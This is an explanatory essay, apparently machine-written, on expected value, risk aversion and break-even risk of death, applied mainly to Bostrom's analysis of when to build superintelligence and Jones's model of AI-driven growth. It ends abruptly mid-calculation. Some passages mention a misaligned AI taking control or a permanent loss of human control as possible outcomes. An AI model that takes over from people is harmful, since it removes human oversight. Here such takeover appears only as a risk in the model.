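# Expected value and risk aversion in decisions about transformative technology

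## What does it mean to refuse a gamble with a better average?

In decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, the expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Risk aversion is a preference for a sure outcome over a gamble whose average is equal or somewhat better. Maximizing expected value and avoiding risk can lead to different choices when a new technology might lengthen most people's lives but might also kill everyone alive. Recent writers discuss this conflict mostly in connection with advanced AI, but it arises for any technology that offers large benefits and carries a fatal risk. Most of the tools for addressing it come from decision theory, economics and ethics.

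A small example contains most of the difficulty. A person can have 40 more years of life for certain. Or the person can flip a fair coin: heads brings 100 more years, and tails brings immediate, painless death. The years are equally healthy either way. The average for the coin flip is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 years,

which is ten more than the safe option. Many readers will refuse the flip anyway, and they will not feel that they have made a mistake in arithmetic.

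In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a coin flip that either doubles a person's remaining lifespan or kills them at once. He thinks few people would accept it, and that they might still refuse if winning also brought $10,000 or an extra year of life. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2018), considered a similar flip with healthy immortality as the prize and suspected that almost no one would take it. "Even I shudder at the possibility," he added. Both are guesses about other people, but a large poll about money points the same way. YouGov offered 15,887 Americans and 4,598 British adults a hypothetical choice between $50,000 at once and an even chance of $1 million, according to Straight Arrow's *The viral ‘$50k or coin-flip for $1M’ question is less about math*. Most chose the $50,000, although the gamble's average payout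 was $500,000, ten times as much.

### Years and utility

The average of 50 years settles the choice only for someone for whom 100 years are exactly two and a half times as good as 40. Decision theorists therefore distinguish the size of an outcome from its utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the person choosing. An option's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the orthodox theory is that people should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility, which may not be the one with the highest average number of years or dollars.

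Utility numbers usually come from asking people about gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least and Bangkok somewhere between. If the traveller would be equally happy with Bangkok or a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

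The same method works for years of life. We can assign immediate death a utility of 0 and 100 more years a utility of 1, then ask someone what chance of getting the 100 years would make the gamble exactly as good as 40 years for certain. If they answer 70%, 40 years has a utility of 0.7 for them. A coin flip between immediate death and 100 years has an expected utility of 0.5, so under expected utility theory, they should refuse it.

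So a person who refuses the flip may be turning down a higher average number of years but not a higher average utility. That is a real defence against the charge of irrationality, but the 0.7 measures only how strongly the person dislikes the gamble, not why. Two people could both answer 70% for quite different reasons, and the method would give them the same number.

### Break-even risk

The coin fixes the chance of death at one half. It is often more useful to let that chance vary and ask how high it could go. The break-even risk is the highest probability of catastrophe (in the one-person example, of immediate death) at which the gamble still scores as well as refusing it. For someone who counts only the average, a risk x is at break-even when

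(1 − x) × 100 = 40, so x = 60%.

Someone who counts only average years should accept the gamble at a 59% chance of death and refuse it at 61%. The break-even risk is 1 − (sure years ÷ years if the gamble succeeds). With 40 sure years and 80 if the gamble succeeds, it is exactly 50%. This is Bostrom's doubling coin, where such a person should be indifferent and one extra year should be enough to make them accept. If success would bring 1,400 years, the break-even risk rises to about 97%, which Bostrom derives for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

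The person who wanted a 70% chance of success has a break-even risk of 30%, half of what someone going by the average alone would accept. Break-even risk is therefore a handy measure of how cautious somebody is.

The choice also depends on what the person stands to lose. One reader of Caplan's 2018 post, David Henderson, replied that he would flip the coin at age 90, or perhaps even at 85. He could give that answer without being unusually fond of risk. Judging by the average alone, someone with four years left who is offered 100 would break even at a 96% risk of death.

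Caplan had asked for such a number ten years earlier on Econlib (2008). He asked readers for the lowest chance of success they would accept in a gamble between living forever at their current age and dying instantly. He found it hard to say he would go below one in three himself. A reader in his early twenties rejected anything over about a 5% chance of death. A 45-year-old wanted a 40% chance of success, and another reader, whose children had grown up, would reluctantly have accepted a 5% chance of success. Their break-even risks of death therefore range from roughly 5% to 95%. These are comments under a blog post, and the readers disagreed about what living forever would involve, so the spread is only suggestive. Still, it seems unlikely that any single figure could represent what people in general would accept.

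Although people disagree about how much risk a given prize is worth, hardly anyone has a break-even risk of zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people think that no chance of $10 could justify any chance of death, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the very small chance of being hit by a car.

### Three reasons for refusing

A person may prefer a certain 40 years of life to an even chance of 100 because they think the years after the fortieth are good but not as good as the first forty. If each later year is worth half as much, 40 years are worth 40 units and 100 years are worth 40 + 30 = 70 units. An even chance of 100 years is then worth 35 units, which is less than the certain 40. Economists call this pattern diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further year or dollar adds less than the one before.

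Discounting, which counts later benefits for less simply because they come later, has a similar effect. At a discount rate of 2% a year, 40 years of life are worth about 27 undiscounted years and 100 years about 43. Half of 43 is less than 27, so the flip is again worth less than the certain 40 years.

Years may not lose value in this way. Caplan noted that happiness stays fairly flat over a lifetime, which suggests that a year late in a long life is worth about as much as an early one. If so, people should be willing to accept a gamble with a very small chance of immortality, and Caplan's own reluctance must have had another cause.

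*Bad outcomes get extra weight.* Another person may value the hundredth year exactly as much as the first and still refuse, because the possibility of ending up with nothing matters so much to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains the difference with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than a single cup, so the second would be worthless. The other would enjoy each of several cups equally, but would need a very valuable upside before giving up a guaranteed minimum.

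These two are hard to distinguish in standard expected utility theory. It can represent the second drinker only as someone who gets less and less pleasure from extra cups, which by assumption is false. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew makes the same point with a birdwatcher in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022). Every new species gives Sheila the same pleasure, however many she has already seen. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she thinks she is equally likely to see 100 or none, depending on whether the migration has started. The risky reserve's average is higher by one bird, yet it seems quite rational for her to choose the safe one.

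Lara Buchak's theory, which Pettigrew uses, handles such cases by giving a one-half chance of the better outcome a weight of less than one half. A chooser whom Pettigrew calls moderately risk-averse treats an even chance of 100 birds as worth about 35 birds for certain. If the birds are replaced with years, this chooser scores the coin flip at 35, against 40 for the alternative. The person for whom later years were worth half gave the coin flip the same score, so this one refusal doesn't show which kind of chooser someone is.

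*Something besides one's own years is at stake.* Most obviously, the gamble may affect other people. Caplan thought his main reason for hesitating might be that the people he cared about would suffer far more from his sudden death than they would gain from his immortality. He added that he would be unenthusiastic about an even chance even if he were fully selfish, so this cannot have been his whole reason. It may be the whole reason for others. A parent of small children could value long life as highly as anyone and still think it wrong to risk the children's upbringing on a coin flip. The parent has a duty to the children, and a bigger prize for the parent does not obviously outweigh it.

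People may also refuse a gamble because they doubt the odds. The example assumes a fair coin, but the odds for a real technology are never that certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mountaineer who has good weather statistics for the region but must still ask whether the data are reliable and whether they apply to the day of the climb. If someone offers the 100-year prize but can say only that the chance of death is between 30% and 80%, the gamble's average could be anywhere from 70 years down to 20. The encyclopedia's entry on rivals to expected utility surveys several decision rules, including the cautious one of judging each option by the least favourable probabilities that one takes seriously. Under that rule the gamble scores 20 and loses to the certain 40, even though the middle of the range, 55%, is below the break-even risk of 60%.

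### The same refusal in a whole society

For one person with one coin, the reason for refusing may not matter much. For a society it matters a great deal.

A planner can have a million people, each with 40 years left to live, flip separate coins that bring either immediate death or another 100 years of life. The total would come very close to 50 million years, against 40 million if nobody flipped. If years after the first 40 are worth half as much, the planner should still refuse, because the total value falls from 40 million units to 35 million, and adding more people wouldn't change that. But if every year has full value, and the planner objects to gambles only because bad outcomes get extra weight, the objection nearly disappears when that weight is applied to the total, since the total is hardly uncertain. The planner would then accept on behalf of a million people a gamble that each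 of them would refuse.

If a single coin flip instead decides the outcome for everyone, the total is either 100 million years or nothing, and the planner who gives bad outcomes extra weight refuses the gamble again. That planner's choice depends on whether people's outcomes are linked, as they are in a catastrophe.

Members of a group may also disagree about whether to take a gamble, and the reason they disagree matters. Pettigrew imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. If the leader goes on, they may reach the summit, or she may fall and seriously injure them all. She has no time to consult the others but knows them well. All eight agree about the odds and put the same value on the summit, on injury and on a safe descent. Three would turn back and five would go on, only because their attitudes to risk differ. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back,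 because someone making a choice that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. This is an intuition about one case, and he does not conclude that risk-averse people should have a veto. He accepts that a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people would refuse the danger. If the three climbers had instead cared less about the summit, there would be much less reason to give their preferences extra weight.

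Caplan's worry about the people he would leave behind does not carry over directly to a gamble that everyone takes together, because a catastrophe would kill those people too, leaving no one to grieve. A society that refuses because it doubts the odds has a reason to find out more, and it might accept after better tests. A duty not to risk other people's lives without their agreement would still be a reason to refuse, even after better tests and with a larger prize.

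### Whose lives go into the average

The coin-flip example involves only one person, so it leaves open whose years a society should count. The person-affecting view, as the term is used here, counts only the interests of people already alive. On this view, a catastrophe is as bad as the loss of all their remaining years, and a technology that adds to those years can make up for a considerable risk.

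On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people also count, even if present choices determine whether those people will ever exist. The loss from a catastrophe then includes every future life it prevents, and longer lives for the present generation may not outweigh that loss.

Bostrom uses the person-affecting view in his calculation and leaves the impersonal view for later work, so his 97% figure is a break-even risk for people alive today.

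## How does life-expectancy arithmetic come to favour large risks?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares building advanced AI to risky surgery for severe heart disease, rejecting the comparison to Russian roulette that critics sometimes make. Someone who declines to play roulette stays as healthy as before, whereas a heart patient who declines surgery may have several months to live, with a small daily risk of death that accumulates. The operation could kill the patient, but if it works it brings many more years in better health.

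Bostrom thinks humanity is in the patient's position. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He expects a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so going without it would also lead to deaths, though more gradually.

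The 2026 paper puts numbers on an older idea. *Superintelligence 27*, an online summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, includes the point that a person-affecting perspective favours speed, because people alive today may die this century and advanced technology might save them.

### Forty years against 1,400

The simplest model in the paper has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. If a launch succeeds, people have about 1,400 years left. If it fails, everyone dies immediately.

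The figure of 1,400 years comes from an assumption about death rates, not a forecast of what medicine will achieve. Healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries die at a rate of roughly 0.05% to 0.08% a year, mostly from external causes rather than illness. Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation treatments would hold everyone's death rate at about that level permanently. When the yearly death rate, called the mortality hazard, is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, just as someone rolling a die needs six rolls on average to get a six. A rate of 0.07%, or 0.0007, gives about 1,400 years. Individual lifespans would vary enormously around that average. Half of all people would be dead after about 970 years, while about 6% would live past 4,000.

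The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. A successful launch would give people 35 times as many years as the 40 they would put at risk, so average remaining life would still increase if the launch failed in 33 cases out of 35. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, the average would be 140 years, three and a half times what people have now. At a one-in-six risk, the odds in Russian roulette with one bullet and six chambers, it would be 1,167 years. Bostrom's objection to the roulette comparison is therefore not about the size of the risk.

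Bostrom calls his assumptions conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections, which kill young people too. When a reader complained that the 1,400-year figure looked arbitrary, he agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate that life expectancy could rise even at high levels of AI risk. The break-even risk depends little on the exact figure. It is 94% with 700 years and 99.7% with 14,000. Replacing the 40 years with 30 or 50 changes the result by less than a percentage point.

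The model also has a general form, which allows for life after a successful launch to be better as well as longer. Let m0 be the mortality hazard without superintelligence and m1 the hazard after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life in each case. Refusing is then worth q0/m0 and success is worth q1/m1, so

break-even risk = 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

In Russian roulette with no prize, surviving changes neither the hazard nor the quality of life, so the fraction in the formula equals one and the break-even risk is zero. The heart patient's break-even risk is high because m0 is much larger than m1.

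Bostrom also considers a case in which success adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing is hard to treat. Comparing 40 years with 60 lowers the break-even risk to 33%. Quality of life matters a great deal in this case. If each later year is twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 67%, and if it is ten times as good, to 93%. With 1,400 years, doubling the quality only raises the break-even risk from 97.1% to 98.6%, because it is already close to 100%.

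A one-in-three chance of killing everyone is still an enormous risk. But the argument depends heavily on how far medicine could extend life. Someone who puts the risk at 50% would launch if success meant 1,400 years of life and refuse if it meant 60.

### What a discount rate does to the prize

In his later models, Bostrom applies a discount rate, so a year of life in the distant future no longer counts for as much as next year. This rate excludes the chance of dying before the later years arrive, which the mortality hazard already covers. With a constant hazard m and a discount rate r, a life is worth 1/(m + r) years.

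He does not give a discounted break-even risk for the choice between launching now and never launching, but we can calculate one from his parameters. At his middle rate of 3%, with hazards of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and no gain in quality:

- refusing is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18.2 discounted years
- success is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or about 32.6 discounted years
- the break-even risk is 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44%.

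If life after a successful launch is twice as good, the prize doubles to about 65 and the break-even risk rises to 72%. The same calculation for his other discount rates gives these results:

| Discount rate | Value of refusing (years) | Value of success (years) | Break-even risk, same quality | Break-even risk, twice the quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 25.0 | 63.6 | 61% | 80% |
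| 3% | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% | 72% |
| 5% | 13.3 | 19.7 | 32% | 66% |

These results fit Bostrom's published tables. At a 3% discount rate, with no quality gain and no prospect of AI becoming safer, the best choice in those tables is to launch at once if the risk is 20% and never to launch if it is 50%.

The break-even risk falls so far because discounting reduces the value of the long life much more than that of the short one. At 3%, a year of life counts for half as much if it is 23 years away and for about 5% as much if it is a century away. Even an endless life would be worth only 33.3 discounted years. The long life was worth 35 times as much as the short one before discounting, but is now worth less than twice as much, and immortality is worth hardly more than 1,400 years.

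At a 3% discount rate, a 20-year-old values a year of life at age 70 at less than a quarter of a year now. That seems steep, and people who reject it will move back up the table towards 97%. People who accept it have a good reason to refuse many of the gambles that the undiscounted average favours. If they also expect success to add only 20 years, their break-even risk is about 15%.

Once future years are discounted, the break-even risk also depends on when people die. Bostrom's constant hazard of 1/40 means that 2.5% of the living die each year. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, that would be some 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 he cites. Real deaths come later than this because they are concentrated in old age. The difference doesn't affect the 97%, which depends only on the average of 40 years, but it lowers the break-even risk under discounting, because the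 years people would lose are nearer than the model assumes. If everyone had exactly 40 years left, refusing would be worth 23.3 discounted years instead of 18.2, and the break-even risk at a 3% discount rate would be 28% instead of 44%. The true figure probably lies between the two.

### Is "never" the right comparison?

Some people want a permanent halt to the development of superintelligence, but other proposals ask for a delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to postpone it until people have developed adequate safeguards, which could take decades. It also cites a statement, signed in late 2025 by tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others, that calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support for superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. Yudkowsky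 and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

The 97% figure therefore has little bearing on most of these proposals. It compares launching now with giving up superintelligence for ever, and waiting might be better than either, just as the heart patient might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. Bostrom accepts this and devotes most of his paper to how long a delay should be. He keeps "never" in the comparison because he worries that a moratorium meant to be temporary could become permanent.

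### Longer lives by other means

The 40-year figure also assumes that medicine will make no great advance without superintelligence. Bostrom does write in the paper that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now, since most people could still expect to be alive. Those 50 years would carry less risk of death than ten years do at today's death rates. DaystarEld, a commenter on the paper's online version, objected that Bostrom admits such a breakthrough would change the answer a great deal but gives no probabilities for biotechnology extending lives over the next 20, 30 or 40 years.

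Bostrom replied to a similar point in the comments, saying that progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far and that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world. He was somewhat more hopeful about cryonics, which preserves people after death so that they might be revived later. He thought there was a fair chance that it already worked well enough, but hardly anyone signs up for it. He gave no numbers for any of these claims.

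If there is a 10% chance that ordinary medicine will give everyone alive today the same 1,400 years, the average without superintelligence rises from 40 years to 176, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to 87%. If the chance is 50%, the break-even risk is 49%. In general, the break-even risk is proportional to the chance that medicine fails to do this. So DaystarEld is right that the omission matters, but someone would have to be about 90% sure of a medical breakthrough to bring the undiscounted break-even risk down to 10%. These figures also favour the objection, because they assume that the breakthrough would come as soon as superintelligence would and reach everybody.

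The discounted figure is more sensitive to assumptions. At a 3% discount rate, a 50% chance of the same breakthrough would cut the break-even risk from 44% to 22%. But Bostrom points out that life without superintelligence also has dangers, including other new technologies. A major war or an engineered pandemic could make the 40-year figure too high, which would raise the break-even risk.

### What success and failure would be like

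In the model, a launch ends either with 1,400 good years for everyone or with everyone's immediate death. Real outcomes could fall between these two or be worse than both.

A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, might take control without killing everyone. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while experts think broader catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of human control, are considerably more likely. Bostrom, who uses "doom" to mean extinction, writes that the highest tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence could be above 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%, because it is far from certain that everyone would die.

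For example, if a takeover has a 50% chance of killing everyone and otherwise leaves people with the 40 years they would have had anyway, the break-even probability of a takeover is about 99% without discounting. At a 3% discount rate it is 61%, compared with 44% if a takeover always kills everyone.

One commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that it omits outcomes worse than death, such as large numbers of people living in inescapable servitude. The commenter thought this could happen even if the AI worked as intended, because it might obey only a few powerful people. Bostrom's formula cannot represent such an outcome because it gives every year of life a positive value, so the worst possible result is zero. If failure meant a life as long as success would bring, and as bad as success would be good, the break-even risk would halve, to 49% without discounting and 22% at a 3% discount rate.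 Nobody in the exchange estimated how likely such an outcome is, but it would lower the break-even risk even if it were not the usual result of failure.

Success might also benefit only some people. Another commenter asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires got the longer lives. Average life expectancy across the world would then rise by about four hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. But if one person in ten gets 1,400 years and the rest keep their 40, the average is 176 years and the break-even risk is 77%. The average would favour launching at any risk below that, even though nine people in ten would risk death and gain nothing.

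Experts' estimates of the danger are mostly well below the break-even risks in the table. The median estimate for extinction is 5%, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that many experts put the chance at around 10%. Even in the discounted model with a prize of only 20 extra years, a 10% risk would be worth taking. But Bostrom's model assumes an immediate launch, while these forecasts are about future AI, which may arrive after years of further safety work. A launch today could be considerably more dangerous than the forecasts suggest.

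### What Bostrom claims for the 97%

One reader objected that the model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone exactly like the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom replied that saying the model shows such a risk to be "acceptable" could be highly misleading. It shows only that, if the assumptions hold, launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to that level. He added that the model ignores how benefits and harms are distributed and the possibility that each extra year is worth less than the one before.

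A critic of the surgery comparison had complained that the analysis leaves no place for the patient's own preferences and hands the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom similarly answered that the patient presumably still makes the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can help with it.

Bostrom told his critics that he would not argue that counting only people already alive is the correct stance, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies.

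In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom calls the paper's statement of its limits "a kind of deniability clause" that would let Bostrom argue for rushing ahead and then, when challenged, say he was only exploring one perspective. Haggstrom holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come.

The criticism has some force against the paper's wording, though it doesn't make the arithmetic wrong for the people it covers. The abstract says flatly that developing superintelligence is not like playing Russian roulette, and mentions the person-affecting stance only in the next sentence. The version on Bostrom's website says it becomes "clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the forum version says only "plausible". The weaker word fits the evidence better, because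 the result depends heavily on the discount rate and on what medicine could achieve.

Earlier work mostly took the impersonal view and arrived at much smaller acceptable risks. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of deploying advanced AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found it worrying that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more.

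## What if extra years or extra wealth count for less and less?

Bostrom gets 97% by counting the thousandth year of life as equal to the first. Doubts about that kind of counting go back to a 1738 paper on risk by the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. In one of his examples, a very poor man holds a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, so it is worth 10,000 ducats on average. Bernoulli thought that the man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. An extra ducat matters more to the poor man than to the rich one.

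Bernoulli proposed that the benefit of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already has, so someone with 2,000 ducats gets half as much benefit from one more ducat as someone with 1,000. Adding up these small benefits gives a logarithmic utility curve, so every doubling of wealth adds the same utility. Under this curve, the ticket holder should sell for 9,000 ducats if the rest of his wealth is below 40,500 ducats, and only someone with more than 49,500 ducats should buy the ticket at that price.

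Bernoulli also applied the curve to the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the average prize, so the average is infinite. Yet he thought any reasonable person would gladly sell a place in the game for 20 ducats. On his curve, the game is worth about six ducats to someone who owns 1,000.

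Economists now mostly use a family of curves that includes Bernoulli's:

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here x is the amount of something good and γ is the curvature, which sets how fast the value of each further unit falls as x grows. Doubling x divides the value of the next unit by 2^γ. With γ = 0 that value stays the same, with γ = 1 it halves, and with γ = 2 it falls to a quarter. (At γ = 1 the formula is undefined, and Bernoulli's logarithm replaces it.) This family of functions is called constant relative risk aversion because a person's attitude to gaining or losing a given proportion of x doesn't depend on how much they have. At γ = 1, for example, people are indifferent between keeping their wealth and taking an even chance of doubling or halving it, whether they own $1,000 or $1 million.

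A value of γ means little until we know what x is. A curvature of γ = 2 is a common assumption when x is consumption, the goods and services a person uses in a year, but it leads to absurd results when x is years of life.

### Curvature over years of life

Bostrom takes his values for life-years from health economists' estimates of how people value longer and shorter lives. His middle value is γ = 0.26, with 0.15 and 0.35 as the low and high cases. Immediate death brings zero years and zero utility, so for any γ below 1 the break-even risk is

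1 − (years if refused ÷ years if successful)^(1−γ).

The table applies this to his choice between 40 years and 1,400. The third column applies the curve to discounted years, as in his models, and assumes no gain in quality of life. The last column considers a coin flip in which tails means death, and shows how many years heads must bring before a person with 40 sure years should accept it.

| Curvature over life-years | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discount rate | Years needed to accept the coin flip |
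|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 44% | 80 |
| 0.15 | 95% | 39% | 90 |
| 0.26 | 93% | 35% | 102 |
| 0.35 | 90% | 32% | 116 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 25% | 160 |
| 0.8 | 51% | 11% | 1,280 |

For the values Bostrom uses, curvature makes much less difference than a 3% discount rate. He concludes that "even substantial risk aversion does not radically alter the overall picture". But it is doubtful whether 0.26 amounts to substantial risk aversion. Someone with that curvature refuses an even chance of 100 more years but would accept for 103. They also refuse a coin flip that would either double a 40-year life or end it, but would take the same prize at a 40% chance of death. Some people may feel that way, but it seems more likely that most of those who refuse such flips would not change their minds for three extra years.

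Extending the curve from ordinary lifespans to 1,400 years raises a further problem. The person in the first section wanted a 70% chance of success before giving up 40 sure years for 100, which fits a curvature of about 0.61. The same curvature implies that this person should accept a 75% risk of death for 1,400 years. The original answer supports that figure only if the curve keeps the same shape over much longer lifespans. The health economists' estimates can't test this, because nobody has ever lived for 1,400 years or had to decide whether to.

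Caplan asked his readers about an even larger prize, living forever. If γ is below 1, an endless life has infinite utility, so a person should accept any risk short of certain death. Every reader who named a limit would then be mistaken, including the one in his early twenties who rejected any risk over about 5%.

### Why a curvature of 1 or more forbids any risk

Raising γ further doesn't help. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and for γ = 2 the utility of x years is −1/x, which is −365 for one day of life, about −8,800 for one hour, and falls without limit as x approaches zero. Any chance of immediate death, however small, then gives a gamble an expected utility of minus infinity, so the break-even risk is exactly zero. A one-in-a-billion chance of death would be too great a risk to take for 1,400 years, and nobody could rationally cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Staying at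 home also carries some risk of dying today, so every option would have an expected utility of minus infinity and the theory could not rank them.

The trouble comes from counting only remaining years, so that death leaves zero. If we count years from birth instead, a 30-year-old who takes the risk ends with 30 years in total if it fails and 1,430 if it succeeds, compared with 70 for refusing. The break-even risk is then 78% with γ = 1, 42% with γ = 2 and 18% with γ = 3. These are at least possible answers, although a newborn would still have to refuse every risk.

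A different remedy is a bounded curve, one with a ceiling that no number of years can exceed. A simple example is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−κx),

where κ is the rate at which further years lose value. If κ is 0.05, each year is worth about 5% less than the one before, so the value of an extra year halves every 14 years. Forty years have a utility of 0.865 and the ceiling is 1, so no success can add more than 0.135. The break-even risk is 13.5% whether the prize is 1,400 years or immortality, and no prize at all would justify the coin flip.

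Unlike the power curve, this curve can represent the answers Caplan's readers gave. If the reader in his early twenties expected to live another 60 years, κ = 0.05 gives almost exactly his 5%. For the 45-year-old who wanted a 40% chance of success, κ would be about 0.015, assuming 35 years left. These two blog comments show that ordinary answers can imply a ceiling, though they can't establish a value for κ.

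Bostrom also tried an exponential curve, but set κ at about 0.004 to match γ = 0.26 for a prize of some 65 discounted, quality-adjusted years. At that κ, the value of an extra year halves every 173 years, and the undiscounted break-even risk is still 85%. He reports that the two curves gave broadly similar launch dates, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he had fitted the exponential curve to the power curve. He notes in the power curve's favour that such curves usually fit the health-economics data better.

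A κ of 0.05 may also make the curve too steep, since the 41st year is then worth less than a seventh of the first. The formula is the same as for a 5% discount rate applied to a life of known length, so someone who already discounts future years and then adds this curve may be discounting them twice for the same reason.

An extreme version of the ceiling puts it at a particular age. In what Bostrom calls the "full cup" stance, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much beyond it adds little. He thinks people find this attractive because they associate old age with illness, loneliness and pain, which a successful superintelligence might remove. He cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence against a cut-off at 70,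 but not against the view that each extra year adds much less value than the last, since that view also implies that people with little time left should value it highly.

### What is a year of life worth?

A new technology might make people richer as well as help them live longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. To answer, he had to specify how much extra consumption is worth relative to being alive.

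Economists infer the dollar value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones uses roughly that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. Average consumption was about $40,000 a year, so a year of life was worth about six times what a person consumed in it.

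A year of life can be worth more than everything a person consumes during it because extra spending has diminishing marginal utility. People buy safety by giving up their least important spending, but if they died they would also lose their food, their housing and everything else they enjoy. If every dollar brought equal utility, a year of life would be worth exactly one year's consumption.

Jones sets the utility of death at zero and adds a constant to the power formula so that being alive is better than being dead. The constant is whatever makes a year of life today worth six years' consumption. With consumption c measured in multiples of the current US average, utility per year is

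- 7 − 1/c when γ = 2
- 6.5 − 1/(2c²) when γ = 3.

Both formulas give a utility of 6 at today's average. Because death now has a utility of zero instead of minus infinity, a curvature of γ = 2 no longer rules out every risk. The formulas also cap utility, at 7 and 6.5, so with γ = 2 a year of unlimited luxury is only one-sixth better than a year of average American life.

That is far less than the doubling of quality of life in some of Bostrom's models. Anyone who accepts a consumption curvature of 2 and still expects life to become twice as good must expect most of the improvement to come from something other than wealth, such as better health. With logarithmic utility, wealth alone could double the quality of life, but only if consumption rose about 400-fold.

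### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In the simpler of Jones's two models, society decides how long to run an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. He calls these risk levels "completely made up". One more year of use raises consumption by 10%. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today, so the added risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, and running the AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten times a year's consumption.

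With logarithmic utility, people should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk. With γ = 3, they should stop after two years and five months, at a risk of 2%. If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, nobody should switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility, because the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption and the gain is only 10%.

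The model assumes that growth ends when the AI is switched off. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, allowed for ordinary growth of 2% a year afterwards and spread the risk over time. For a curvature just above 1, this cut the best running time from 37 years to 15, which lowered the total risk from about 31% to 14%. With a curvature of 2 or 3, society should no longer switch the AI on. Ordinary growth made less difference when Houlden assumed AI would raise growth well above 10% a year.

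Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's first one. Society either adopts the AI permanently or never does, and any catastrophe happens immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people die at a rate of 1% a year, for a life expectancy of 100 years. The discount rate is 1%. He calculated the break-even risk for two levels of growth, with and without a halving of the death rate:

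| Curvature over consumption | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The calculation for γ = 2 is short. The discount rate and the death rate add up to 0.02, so a constant utility of 7 a year for life would be worth 7/0.02 = 350. From this we subtract the shortfall from having only finite consumption, which shrinks as people get richer:

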